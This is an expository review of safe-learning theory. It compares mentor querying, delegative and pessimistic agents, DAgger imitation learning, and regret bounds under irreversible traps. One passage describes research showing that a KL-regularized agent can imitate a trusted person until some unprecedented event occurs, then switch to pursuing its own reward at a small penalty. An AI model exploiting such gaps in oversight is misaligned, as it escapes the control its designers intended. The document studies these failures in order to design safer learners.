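# Asking, Deferring and Abstaining: Imitation Learning, Learning to Defer and Reject Options Compared with Mentor Querying

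## Asking for help when mistakes may be permanent

In mentor querying, a machine learning system that is unsure what to do can ask a more competent person or program before it acts. This suits tasks where some mistakes cannot be remedied. For example, a surgical robot can leave a difficult cut to a surgeon, and a robotic car can return control to a human driver. The system should need less help over time and do no irreparable damage while it learns.

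Other branches of machine learning also let a learner seek help or hold back, mostly to address different concerns. In interactive imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's behaviour and asks the expert for corrections as it goes. In learning to defer, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) learns which cases to pass to an expert, whose answer is final even if it is wrong. A classifier with a reject option may abstain, meaning it gives no answer. Each field has its own theorems about how well the learner does and how much help it uses. The relevance of these theorems to an operating theatre depends mostly on what happens after a mistake.

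### States, rewards and regret

Much of the theory uses the language of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give the textbook definitions in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the position of a self-driving car or the condition of a patient. An action is a choice available in that state, such as a direction to drive or a drug to prescribe. Each action brings a reward, here a number between 0 and 1, and moves the environment to a new state, often partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state; some policies also use the whole history. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps over which the agent's performance counts. Many theories divide time into episodes, with a reset after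 each one that returns the agent to a starting state whatever it did before.

An expert is any person or policy the learner may consult. A mentor is an expert whom the learner consults before an action takes effect, and whose choice is then used. A query is one request for the right action or label in one situation.

Regret is the shortfall of the learner's total reward against that of a comparison policy. Chen and colleagues use the best possible policy as the comparison, while work on mentors often uses the mentor, who may be fallible. Theorists generally ask for sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. This is the usual formal sense in which an agent "learns" its environment. For example, a regret of 2√T is 20 after 100 steps and 200 after 10,000, so the average regret per step falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and keeps falling as T grows.

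### Two environments and one first move

A trap is a state from which lost reward can never be regained. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show how traps affect learning. An agent starts in a state with two actions, a and b. Each time it takes a, it stays in that state and earns 1. If it ever takes b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 from then on, whatever it does. A second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped, and the agent does not know which environment it is in.

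Before its first action, the algorithm has no observations that distinguish the two environments. Let p be the probability that its first action is a. It immediately enters the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so over 1,000 steps the expected regret in the worse environment is about 500 or more. Doubling the horizon doubles this bound. No learning algorithm can avoid the bound, because it holds for every value of p.

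Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove the same thing for a near-identical pair, in which the first action leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. The worst-case regret is at least one half per step, and only a fair coin toss achieves that bound. They attribute this to the agent visiting the deciding state only once, so that it learns which action was right one step too late to use the knowledge. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor try it.

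More computing power or better statistics would not help, because the missing fact is not in any data the agent could have gathered safely and must come from an outside source. One query is enough here. If a mentor who avoids traps makes the first move while the agent watches, the agent knows from then on which action is safe. Kosoy builds an algorithm on this idea for environments with finitely many states.

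### A thousand steps

A competent machine has a problem related to the one in Kosoy's example, which may look contrived because the agent is completely ignorant. Suppose the machine acts for T = 1,000 steps, earns 1 for each correct step, and errs independently with probability 0.001 on each step.

Suppose a machine follows a policy with a 0.001 chance of error on each of 1,000 steps, and each step without an error earns a reward of 1. If an error forfeits only that step's reward, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If an error ends all reward, the machine has a 0.999^1,000 chance, about 0.37, of finishing without one. Its expected total reward is the sum of its chances of having made no error by each step, about 632, so its expected loss is about 368 of the possible 1,000.

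For a small error rate ε, the first loss is εT and the second is roughly εT²/2. To bring the second loss down to 1 as well, the machine would have to make only about two mistakes in a million steps, which is 500 times less often.

The example also shows why an average error rate that goes to zero can be little reassurance. Suppose the error rate is 1/T per step, so that a machine built for a longer task is proportionally more careful. The average number of errors per step then goes to zero as T grows, so regret measured by counting errors is sublinear. But the chance of finishing the task without any errors stays at about 0.37, however long the task is.

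Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the payoffs of each step, where standard theory adds them. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They require subconstant regret, meaning that the learner's total shortfall against the mentor, not just the average per step, must go to zero as the task length T grows. Although losses accumulate during a task, the total can be smaller for a longer task because the learner knows T beforehand and can choose more cautious settings. They prove that, even with a mentor available, a learner that asks less and less often cannot guarantee this in general, so they add conditions on the mentor's policy.

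### How regret bounds assume the trap away

Reinforcement learning still has many regret bounds, but they either rest on assumptions that exclude Kosoy's pair or measure regret in a way that doesn't count the losses the pair causes.

The most direct assumption is that there are no traps. In the usual form of this assumption, weak communication, there is one set of states within which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent eventually leaves all other states for good whatever it does, so every mistake is temporary. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens to an agent that explores eagerly when a stronger no-traps assumption, ergodicity, is false. Their agents are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, they end up acting as well as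 possible from whatever situation they are then in. Such an agent must keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or pass permanently out of the agent's reach. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

The strong version of the theorem applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, and only if the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent there could stop exploring. The theorem does not cover learners that aim to succeed in a narrower range of environments or that have good prior knowledge. It does show that exploration that is harmless in a world without traps can be fatal in a world with them.

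Resets are the second way around the problem. If the 1,000-step machine is reset every 100 steps, a fatal error loses at most the rest of its episode, and the expected loss falls from 368 to about 49. The chance of at least one fatal error in the 1,000 steps is still 63 per cent. That hardly matters in a simulator, but if each fatal error wrecks a car, that chance matters, and the expected loss does not measure it.

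Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how much resets matter in practice. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm moves objects on a table, and an object that falls off is out of reach for good. As they moved the targets step by step closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 0.10 to 0.95 among learners without resets and stayed at zero among learners with them. When they then added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often but no run ended permanently stuck. This control makes the result persuasive because it rules out the explanation that targets near an edge are just harder to hit.

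In another task from the same benchmark, an agent has to cross a region whose pull is stronger than its motor. One method, which plans with a learned model of the environment, learned a policy that crosses at speed and never gets caught. The agent did get caught while exploring, however, so a test of only the finished policy would have shown a perfect safety record.

The third way around the problem is to forgive past errors when computing regret. Kosoy describes a version in which each episode's regret starts from wherever the earlier episodes left the agent, so a trap it has already entered is treated as part of the starting conditions. More generally, one can compare the learner with the reference policy only on the states the learner itself reaches. This gives an absurd result in the Heaven or Hell problem. Suppose the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell. If regret compares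 the rewards each collects along its own path, as Plaut and colleagues require, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1, or 999 when T is 1,000. If the comparison uses only the agent's states, no step after the first adds regret, because the mentor could do no better in Hell.

Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that once an agent is in a trap, all actions are equally bad and therefore optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, an agent even has to explore the traps, in case one contains a large reward.

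Bounding the reward of a single step also partly rules out catastrophe, though less explicitly, because no action can then be ruinous by itself. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes that bound and lets a single action lose any amount of reward, with no mentor to ask.

### How hard a rule is to learn

A learner with a mentor has to work out the mentor's rule from a limited number of answers. This is easier for some classes of rules than for others. For rules with two possible answers, theorists measure the difficulty in two ways.

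The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, a class might contain every rule of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than some cut-off". For a single distance, these rules can give either answer, depending on the cut-off. But no rule in the class can answer "drive on" for the nearer of two distances and "brake" for the farther, so the VC dimension is 1. A class with a small VC dimension is easy to learn from random examples.

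The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the adversary picks each input after watching the learner so far and some rule in the class fits all the answers (realizability). It is infinite for the braking rules, because the adversary can pick a distance in the middle of the range where the cut-off may still lie, declare the learner's guess wrong, and repeat this in the remaining half forever. Random distances would rarely land in that shrinking range. Sublinear regret against an unrestricted adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension, but a finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can only choose a distribution that is not too concentrated on any small set of inputs.

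Neither dimension measures how much harm a mistake does. In Kosoy's pair, the learner has two rules to consider, "always a" and "always b". Both dimensions equal 1, which is as easy as a nontrivial learning problem gets. A sensible learner makes at most one mistake, but it loses everything if it makes that mistake.

### Four questions for every method

Methods that let a learner ask for help, or hold back, differ on four points that decide how far a guarantee reaches.

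1. Who acts after a query? In Kosoy's setting the mentor does, and the mentor's action affects the environment just as the agent's own would have. In DAgger, a well-known imitation-learning algorithm, the expert labels states that the learner has already reached, and a label cannot take back what the learner did there. After an abstention, possibly nobody acts.

2. What does the learner observe? Kosoy's agent sees the mentor's action, the state that follows and the reward. The learners of Plaut, Zhu and Russell see the mentor's action when they ask, and never a payoff, on the grounds that people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. In ordinary online learning the correct answer arrives after every step, free of charge.

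3. How does the theory score the learner? The yardstick may be the best policy or only the mentor's, applied to the learner's own states or to those the mentor would have reached. Losses may add up or survival chances multiply. The score may cover the whole period of learning or just the finished policy. Query cost needs its unit too, since one expert answer per state and one per episode are very different demands on somebody's time.

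4. What does the guarantee assume about recovery? A useful quantity here is the recovery cost, written u: the most that one wrong action can add to total future cost if the expert acts from then on. For the 1,000-step machine whose errors cost a single step, u is 1. For the machine whose errors end all reward, u is 1,000, because an error on the first step leaves even a perfect expert nothing to collect.

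## Handing actions to a mentor in environments with traps

One move by the mentor is enough in the two-environment example, but an agent in a larger environment also needs a rule for when to ask. Kosoy gives one for delegative reinforcement learning, a setting where the mentor is called an "advisor" and a query is called a "delegation". In each round, the agent either acts on its own or delegates.

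The agent begins with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The guarantee holds only if one of these hypotheses is true. The agent already knows the reward for each state.

### Acting only as the mentor might

The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief in each, and for a fixed number of rounds follows a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
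2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not discarded. If the mentor has some chance of taking the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
3. After each round, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and the mentor's action if there was one.
4. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η.

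Suppose a machine runs a water pump and earns 0.2 per step on the low setting, 0.5 on medium and 1 on high. It has two hypotheses, equally likely at first. Under the first, the pipe is strong, and the mentor picks low and medium 40 per cent of the time each and high 20 per cent. Under the second, the pipe is weak and the high setting bursts it permanently, so the mentor picks low and medium half the time each and never picks high.

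When the machine draws the weak-pipe hypothesis, it runs the pump on medium without asking, because the mentor might do that under either hypothesis. When it draws the strong-pipe hypothesis, the best setting is high, which the mentor would never choose if the pipe were weak, so the machine delegates. If the mentor then picks high, the pipe must be strong, and the machine uses high from then on. Each time the mentor picks something else, the odds of a strong pipe fall by a fifth. With η = 0.01, the machine drops the strong-pipe hypothesis after 21 such choices and stays on medium.

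If the pipe is strong, the machine asks the mentor about five times on average and then earns a reward of 1 per step, while the mentor averages 0.48. The machine can outperform its mentor because it uses the mentor's behaviour to find out which actions are safe, and its own model to work out which safe action earns the most reward. There is also a 0.9 per cent chance that the mentor avoids high 21 times in a row even though the pipe is strong, in which case the machine wrongly concludes that the pipe is not strong and chooses medium forever.

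The agent can take an action on its own in a state where it has never seen the mentor act, if all the surviving hypotheses agree that the mentor might take that action there.

### The ε-sane mentor

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run and, in every state, takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. The first condition means that the mentor never enters a trap. The pump's mentor is ε-sane for any ε below 0.2.

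The second condition is weak. If no action is dangerous, even a mentor who acts at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to such a mentor would do as badly as the mentor forever, so always delegating is not enough to achieve the regret bound.

The first condition is much stronger, because "never" means with probability zero. A surgeon who makes a fatal slip once in a million operations is not ε-sane for any ε. The algorithm relies on this condition because its test permits any action the mentor might take, even one with a probability of one in a million.

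The phrase "in every state" is also demanding because it includes the states that the agent's own actions lead to. A surgeon who is safe alone may not be safe when taking over halfway through an unfamiliar procedure that a machine began. It might help if the machine kept notes on its plan as part of the state the mentor sees. A sensible mentor would not go ahead with a procedure that was not explained in the notes, so a machine limited to actions the mentor might take would not go ahead with it either.

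Kosoy's first account of the setting, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), already allowed for a mentor who is not optimal. A further variant, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, relaxes the condition on traps. It divides states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and lets the mentor lose some long-term value in the dangerous ones. The regret bound then also depends on how fast the mentor loses value there and how long the best policy takes to get out of danger. The relaxed condition matters if the agent is supposed to stop disasters that its mentor could not.

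*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work, describes another extension in which the agent, under certain assumptions, also avoids states where something has tampered with its rewards or the mentor's advice. Such states work like traps, and a mentor who never enters them can help the agent recognize the actions that lead there.

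### What the bounds come to

Kosoy discounts future rewards instead of stopping at step T, so a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of T. Multiplying the total regret by 1 − γ gives normalized regret, which lies between 0 and 1 and is similar to an average per step.

The two main results are that normalized regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ is 10⁻⁸, the effective horizon is 100 million steps. Ignoring constant factors, the agent loses about 1% of the attainable reward and delegates about 100 times. A horizon 16 times as long would halve the normalized regret and double the number of delegations.

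The bound on queries follows from how much information each query provides. When the agent delegates while following a sampled hypothesis, that hypothesis assigns a probability above ε to the mentor taking the proposed action, while some other surviving hypothesis assigns it zero. Each of the two hypotheses has a probability of at least η, so the mentor's answer provides, on average, at least on the order of ηε nats of information. Identifying the true hypothesis among N equally likely ones requires only ln N nats, so the expected number of queries is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

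This argument favours a large η, but a large η also makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis, which happens with a probability of up to η(N − 1). Once the agent has discarded it, nothing keeps the agent out of traps. Kosoy balances these two effects by shrinking η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). Part of the 0.01 of lost reward therefore comes from a small chance of losing nearly everything. That chance goes to zero as the horizon grows, but only because the designer chooses η in advance to suit the horizon. With a fixed η, the risk would stay the same however long the task.

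The constants are less encouraging. The full regret bound is

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified, A is the number of actions, and t measures the average cost of a mistake that is not fatal, much as the recovery cost u does. The bound thus grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). The table sets C and every factor without N in it to 1, and keeps 1 − γ at 10⁻⁸.

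| Hypotheses (N) | Normalized regret | Scale of the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 215 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 5,900 |
| 100 | 14.6 | 314,000 |

Normalized regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound for 100 hypotheses gives no information. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take a horizon of about 5 × 10²⁰ steps. The true regret may be far smaller than the bound.

The last column gives only a scale for the number of queries, because Kosoy bounds the probability of exceeding a given number rather than the average. The probability of making more than ten times as many queries as the scale is at most about a tenth, plus a term the size of the regret bound, again leaving out the constant C. The extra term covers runs in which the agent has discarded the true hypothesis and may keep querying for much longer.

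Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's regret bound as growing linearly with the number of states. The bound in the theorem depends on the number of hypotheses, N, which can make it better or much worse than a bound linear in states. It is no larger for ten hypotheses about a million states than for ten hypotheses about five states. But if an environment has 20 states, and in each of them either of two actions might be the safe one, there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, and N^(3/2) is about a billion.

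### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) removes the most restrictive part of Kosoy's result, the finite list. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, which can include every environment a computer program could simulate. The next observation may depend on the whole history, so no situation has to recur. The agent also has a countable set of models of the mentor's policy.

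The agent takes world-models in order of current probability, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It then scores each policy by the lowest expected reward the policy would earn in any of those models, and picks the policy with the highest score. Cohen and Hutter call this score the pessimistic value.

For example, suppose three models have probabilities 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.2 and 0 under these models, and a modest plan is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models and picks the bold plan, because its average value is 0.61 and the modest plan's is 0.56. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and picks the modest plan, because its worst case is 0.5 and the bold plan's is 0.2. With β = 0.98, it would also consider the third model.

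An agent like this would explore very little, so it needs the mentor to show it what else is possible. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, and the sampled mentor would earn 0.8 against a pessimistic value of 0.5, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, which means that every policy would earn nothing in at least one plausible world.

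Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that the agent's set of world models contains the true world and its set of mentor models contains the true mentor. They also assume that real rewards always exceed some small positive number, so the zero case arises only finitely often.

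Both results are weaker than they may appear. The theorem implies that the share of steps with a query goes to zero, at an unknown speed. It does not imply that the agent queries the mentor only finitely many times, although Rohin Shah describes it that way in a reply to Cohen's online summary of the work. For example, if the probability of a query at step t is 1/t, that probability goes to zero, but the expected number of queries is about 7.5 over 1,000 steps and 14.4 over a million, and it grows without limit.

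The value result compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position. As Plaut and colleagues point out, past errors do not count against the agent under this kind of guarantee, so even an agent already in Hell satisfies it. Protection against traps has to come from a separate theorem.

### Events without precedent

That theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of accident. For a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause the event unless the mentor's action has already caused it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, but it must be simple enough to compute, and the choice of world-models determines what counts as simple enough.

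The proof uses a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Before the event, every observation fits this model and the true world equally well, so experience can't make the model less plausible relative to the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering this model, any policy that immediately causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then does something else, or defers if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero.

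The probability that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, then 1 − β must be at most 10⁻⁷ to guarantee that the risk of failure over the agent's lifetime is no more than 1 per cent. If the mentor first takes every action for a trial period, and this raises the agent's probability for the true world to 0.5, then 1 − β can be 50 times larger.

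Designers cannot just calculate β from this formula, because w depends on which world is true and c depends on an event they may be unable to describe. More complicated events have less plausible twins and need a higher β. No single β covers every event, and one that did would be useless, because every step produces a history that has never occurred before.

An action can also make a later disaster likely without causing it immediately. The online summary of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michaelcohen, 2020) addresses this delayed harm. Taking such an action is itself an immediate event, so the theorem can cover it. But recognizing that an action will probably lead to a disaster may take far more computation than recognizing the disaster itself, and then the theorem might not apply.

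Another gap appears in one of the paper's examples, where a mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it can outperform its mentor. But an outside observer will also eventually become 99 per cent sure that the coin is not fair, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

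If β is close to 1 and the theorem on precedent covers this event, the agent is unlikely to make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The mentor probably makes it instead, with an ordinary flip of a fair coin. This example is harmless, but it shows that the agent can create a situation in which the mentor's normal behaviour has an unprecedented result. We therefore have to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster even in situations it would hardly ever have reached alone. Kosoy makes that assumption explicit by requiring sanity in every state.

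### What each agent needs from its mentor

| | Delegative agent | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | One of N, with finitely many states | One of a countable set, with no limit on memory of the past |
| Mentor | Never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε | Any policy in a countable set |
| Comparison | The best policy, from the start | The mentor, from the agent's current position |
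| Loss of reward | Average per step of order T^(−1/4) | None in the limit, at an unknown rate |
| Queries | Of order T^(1/4), with high probability | Probability per step goes to zero, at an unknown rate |

Cohen and Hutter appear to assume much less about the mentor, but they also guarantee less. If the mentor is a driver who occasionally crashes, Kosoy's theorem does not apply. Cohen and Hutter's theorems still hold, but the agent only has to match a driver who crashes, and once the mentor has crashed, crashing is no longer unprecedented. To conclude that the agent probably avoids a catastrophe altogether, we must also assume that the mentor would not cause one, which is close to the first half of Kosoy's definition.

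The second half of the definition explains the difference in performance. Because Kosoy's mentor sometimes takes the best action, the agent can find that action, confirm that it is safe and keep using it. It could not learn the best action this way from a mentor who always takes a safe but mediocre one. The pessimistic agent may outperform such a mentor if its models are good enough, but Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that it does as well.

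The two agents have similar safety guarantees. As long as Kosoy's agent has not discarded the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the mentor might take, because the algorithm checks for this. Cohen and Hutter derive almost the same property from the theorem on precedent. As β approaches 1, the probability that their agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided that such actions are simple enough to recognize.

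### Cost, and later attempts

Kosoy's algorithm is easy to run with a short list of hypotheses and a small environment, but a realistic list would be enormous. The pessimistic agent cannot feasibly be run with any rich set of world-models, because it would have to weigh them all and plan against the worst of them. Its lack of a rate is harder to fix. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments, and they know of no finite-time performance bound there.

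The pessimistic agent may also be too cautious to be useful. Michaelcohen is unsure how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety, and expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act. In his reply, Shah also doubts that any method that knows nothing of human values can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. Neither doubt has been proved, but the arithmetic above supports both, because with a β of 0.9999999 the agent can reject a plan on the basis of a very improbable model.

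For practical use, michaelcohen suggests replacing the search over all models with an adversary, a program that looks for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. A more common shortcut is to train a model to predict what a trusted person would do and penalize the agent for departing from those predictions. Developers of language models do this with a penalty called KL regularization, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities stray from the predicted ones.

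*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that this shortcut can fail where the agent most needs a mentor. When something simple but unprecedented happens, a Bayesian predictor has no data on how the trusted person behaves afterward, so it must give some weight to many simple possibilities, including that the person would start to pursue the agent's reward. The agent can then switch to a nearly optimal policy for its reward at a small, bounded penalty. If nothing is urgent, it can imitate the person until such an event occurs and then switch, since there are always more simple events that haven't happened yet.

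Averaging over hypotheses about the person causes the problem. Given the same uncertainty, Kosoy's agent would instead delegate to the mentor if even one surviving hypothesis implied that the mentor would never take the action.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep the worst-case idea but drop the mentor. They compare it to consulting a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member sees, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct member's. Since some theories are more plausible than others, they multiply each theory's probability by the probability of harm it implies, and use the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product.

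For independent observations from a fixed source, they prove that this estimate eventually stays at or above the true probability of harm if the true theory is among countably many candidates. They do not say how much data this takes. A system could use the estimate to block any action that looks too dangerous, but it would still need a source of data about harm and a safe action to take instead.

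Other researchers have studied narrower versions of the problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda later studied an agent that only imitates its mentor. Plaut and colleagues obtained regret bounds for infinite state spaces by assuming that the action a mentor takes in one state is nearly as good in similar states.

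## DAgger: expert labels on the states the learner reaches

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the learner acts and the expert says afterwards what the right action would have been, whereas Kosoy's mentor acts when the agent asks for help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed DAgger to correct a fault in the simplest way of copying an expert.

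### Behavior cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. An expert performs the task, a recorder saves each state and the action the expert took there, and a standard learning algorithm fits a policy to these pairs. The learner does not act until training is over.

Standard learning theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. A cloned policy breaks this assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions help determine which states come next. Suppose a cloned driver drifts towards the kerb. The expert never drove that close to it, so the training data contain no example of how to steer back. The clone's next action is a guess and may take the car even further from the states in the data.

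Let ε be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from the expert's own runs, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell had earlier proved that the clone's expected total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). At worst, the clone never recovers and incurs a cost of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost, summed over all t, is at most T²ε and can never exceed T.

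For the 1,000-step machine whose errors end all reward, this sum is the expected loss of 368. The bound T²ε is 1,000, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than that.

Errors can compound even if an expert could correct each one immediately. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item to help predict the next. In training, the previous item is always correct, and the program errs once in 1,000 items. In use, the previous item is the program's own prediction, so after one slip its answers stay wrong until another slip makes them right again. The program is then expected to get about 284 of 1,000 items wrong.

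Adding demonstrations may not improve a cloned policy. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. The cloned policy did not improve as they added laps by a human driver, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the clone had no example of what to do right next to an obstacle.

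### The algorithm

DAgger gets the missing examples by letting the learner go wrong and asking what to do there.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy for one or more episodes of T steps.
3. The expert labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
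4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the learner keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In this basic version, the labels don't affect the episode they describe. An optional setting lets the expert choose the action on a random share of the steps, as long as that share shrinks towards zero over the rounds. On Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,250 units long, Mario travelled 3,030 units on average when the expert's share halved every round, against 2,980 in the basic version. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert made the data more varied by freeing Mario from places where he would have stayed stuck.

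DAgger's policy almost never fell off the kart track after five rounds and never fell off after 15. SMILe, an older method that chooses at random among several policies as it drives, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Each round was one lap and required about 1,000 expert labels, so 15 rounds required about 15,000. Later methods try to use fewer labels by choosing which states to ask the expert about.

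### Why the guarantee holds

The states the learner reaches change whenever its policy changes. Ross and colleagues handle this by treating the rounds as an online learning problem, in which the learner must do well even if an opponent picks each round's test. In round i the learner picks a policy, and its loss is its average disagreement with the expert on the states that policy reaches.

A no-regret algorithm keeps its average loss over N rounds within γ of the loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight for the states of all rounds together, and γ goes to zero as N grows. Retraining on all the data so far is called Follow-the-Leader, and it is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Squared error often has this property, so the learner minimizes something like squared error instead of the number of disagreements.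 With a strongly convex loss, γ shrinks roughly as 1/N.

Each loss in that average measures a policy on the states it reaches. If the average over 20 rounds is 0.002, at least one of the 20 policies has a loss of at most 0.002 on its own states. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because it measures error only on states the expert reaches.

The rest of the proof uses this error rate to bound the learner's extra cost. Suppose the learner acts for the first k steps of an episode and the expert acts for the rest. Raising k from 0 to T, one step at a time, takes us from the expert acting throughout to the learner acting throughout. Each increase changes who acts on a single step, and the expert acts on all later steps either way. The change adds no cost if the two would choose the same action, and at most u, the recovery cost, if they would not. Over all T changes, the learner's extra cost is at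 most uTε, where ε is now its error rate on its own states. After on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithms, at least one policy comes within a constant of this bound.

Here ε is the loss of the best single policy in the learner's class on all the states of all the rounds, and the proof doesn't show that it is small. If no policy in the class can copy the expert on those states, the guarantee is weak. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, also states that DAgger's bounds rely on achievable loss at the visited states and do not guarantee performance from finite data. Ross and colleagues do allow for a finite number of sampled episodes, but their proof then needs a number of rounds of order u²T². With u = 2 and T = 1,000, this is four million rounds, ignoring constants. They expect that a sharper analysis could reduce the number to about order T, and 15 rounds were enough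 in the kart experiment.

### What recovery does to the bound

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the cloning bound T²ε is 1,000. The DAgger bound uTε is 2 if u = 2, and 1,000 if u = T. The comparison is slightly too favorable to DAgger because it uses the same ε for two different error rates. A low error rate can be harder to achieve on the learner's states than on the expert's, since the learner reaches more kinds of bad states.

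*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) interprets the recovery cost u as the number of steps an expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. The kart program steers five times a second, so a driver who needs two seconds to return to the middle of the track would have a recovery cost of up to about 10. If the expert cannot recover, u is of order T and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

Because u is a maximum, one bad possibility is enough to make it large. On a road along a cliff, u is close to T even if nearly all steering errors are harmless. Suppose 99 per cent of the 1,000-step machine's errors lose one step of reward and 1 per cent end all reward. Its expected loss is about 6, with 1 from the small errors and 5 from the 1 per cent chance of a fatal one, but the bound is still 1,000. A large u therefore means that the theorem gives no reason to think DAgger's policy is safe,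 but it doesn't show that the policy is dangerous. DAgger also does nothing in particular to make fatal errors rarer than harmless ones, because its training loss depends on how far the learner's action is from the expert's, not on the consequences of the difference.

### Errors during training

The factor u concerns the finished policy. DAgger also relies on recovery during data collection, because partly trained policies act in the environment. The theorem leaves out the losses from their actions and guarantees only that at least one policy in the sequence is good.

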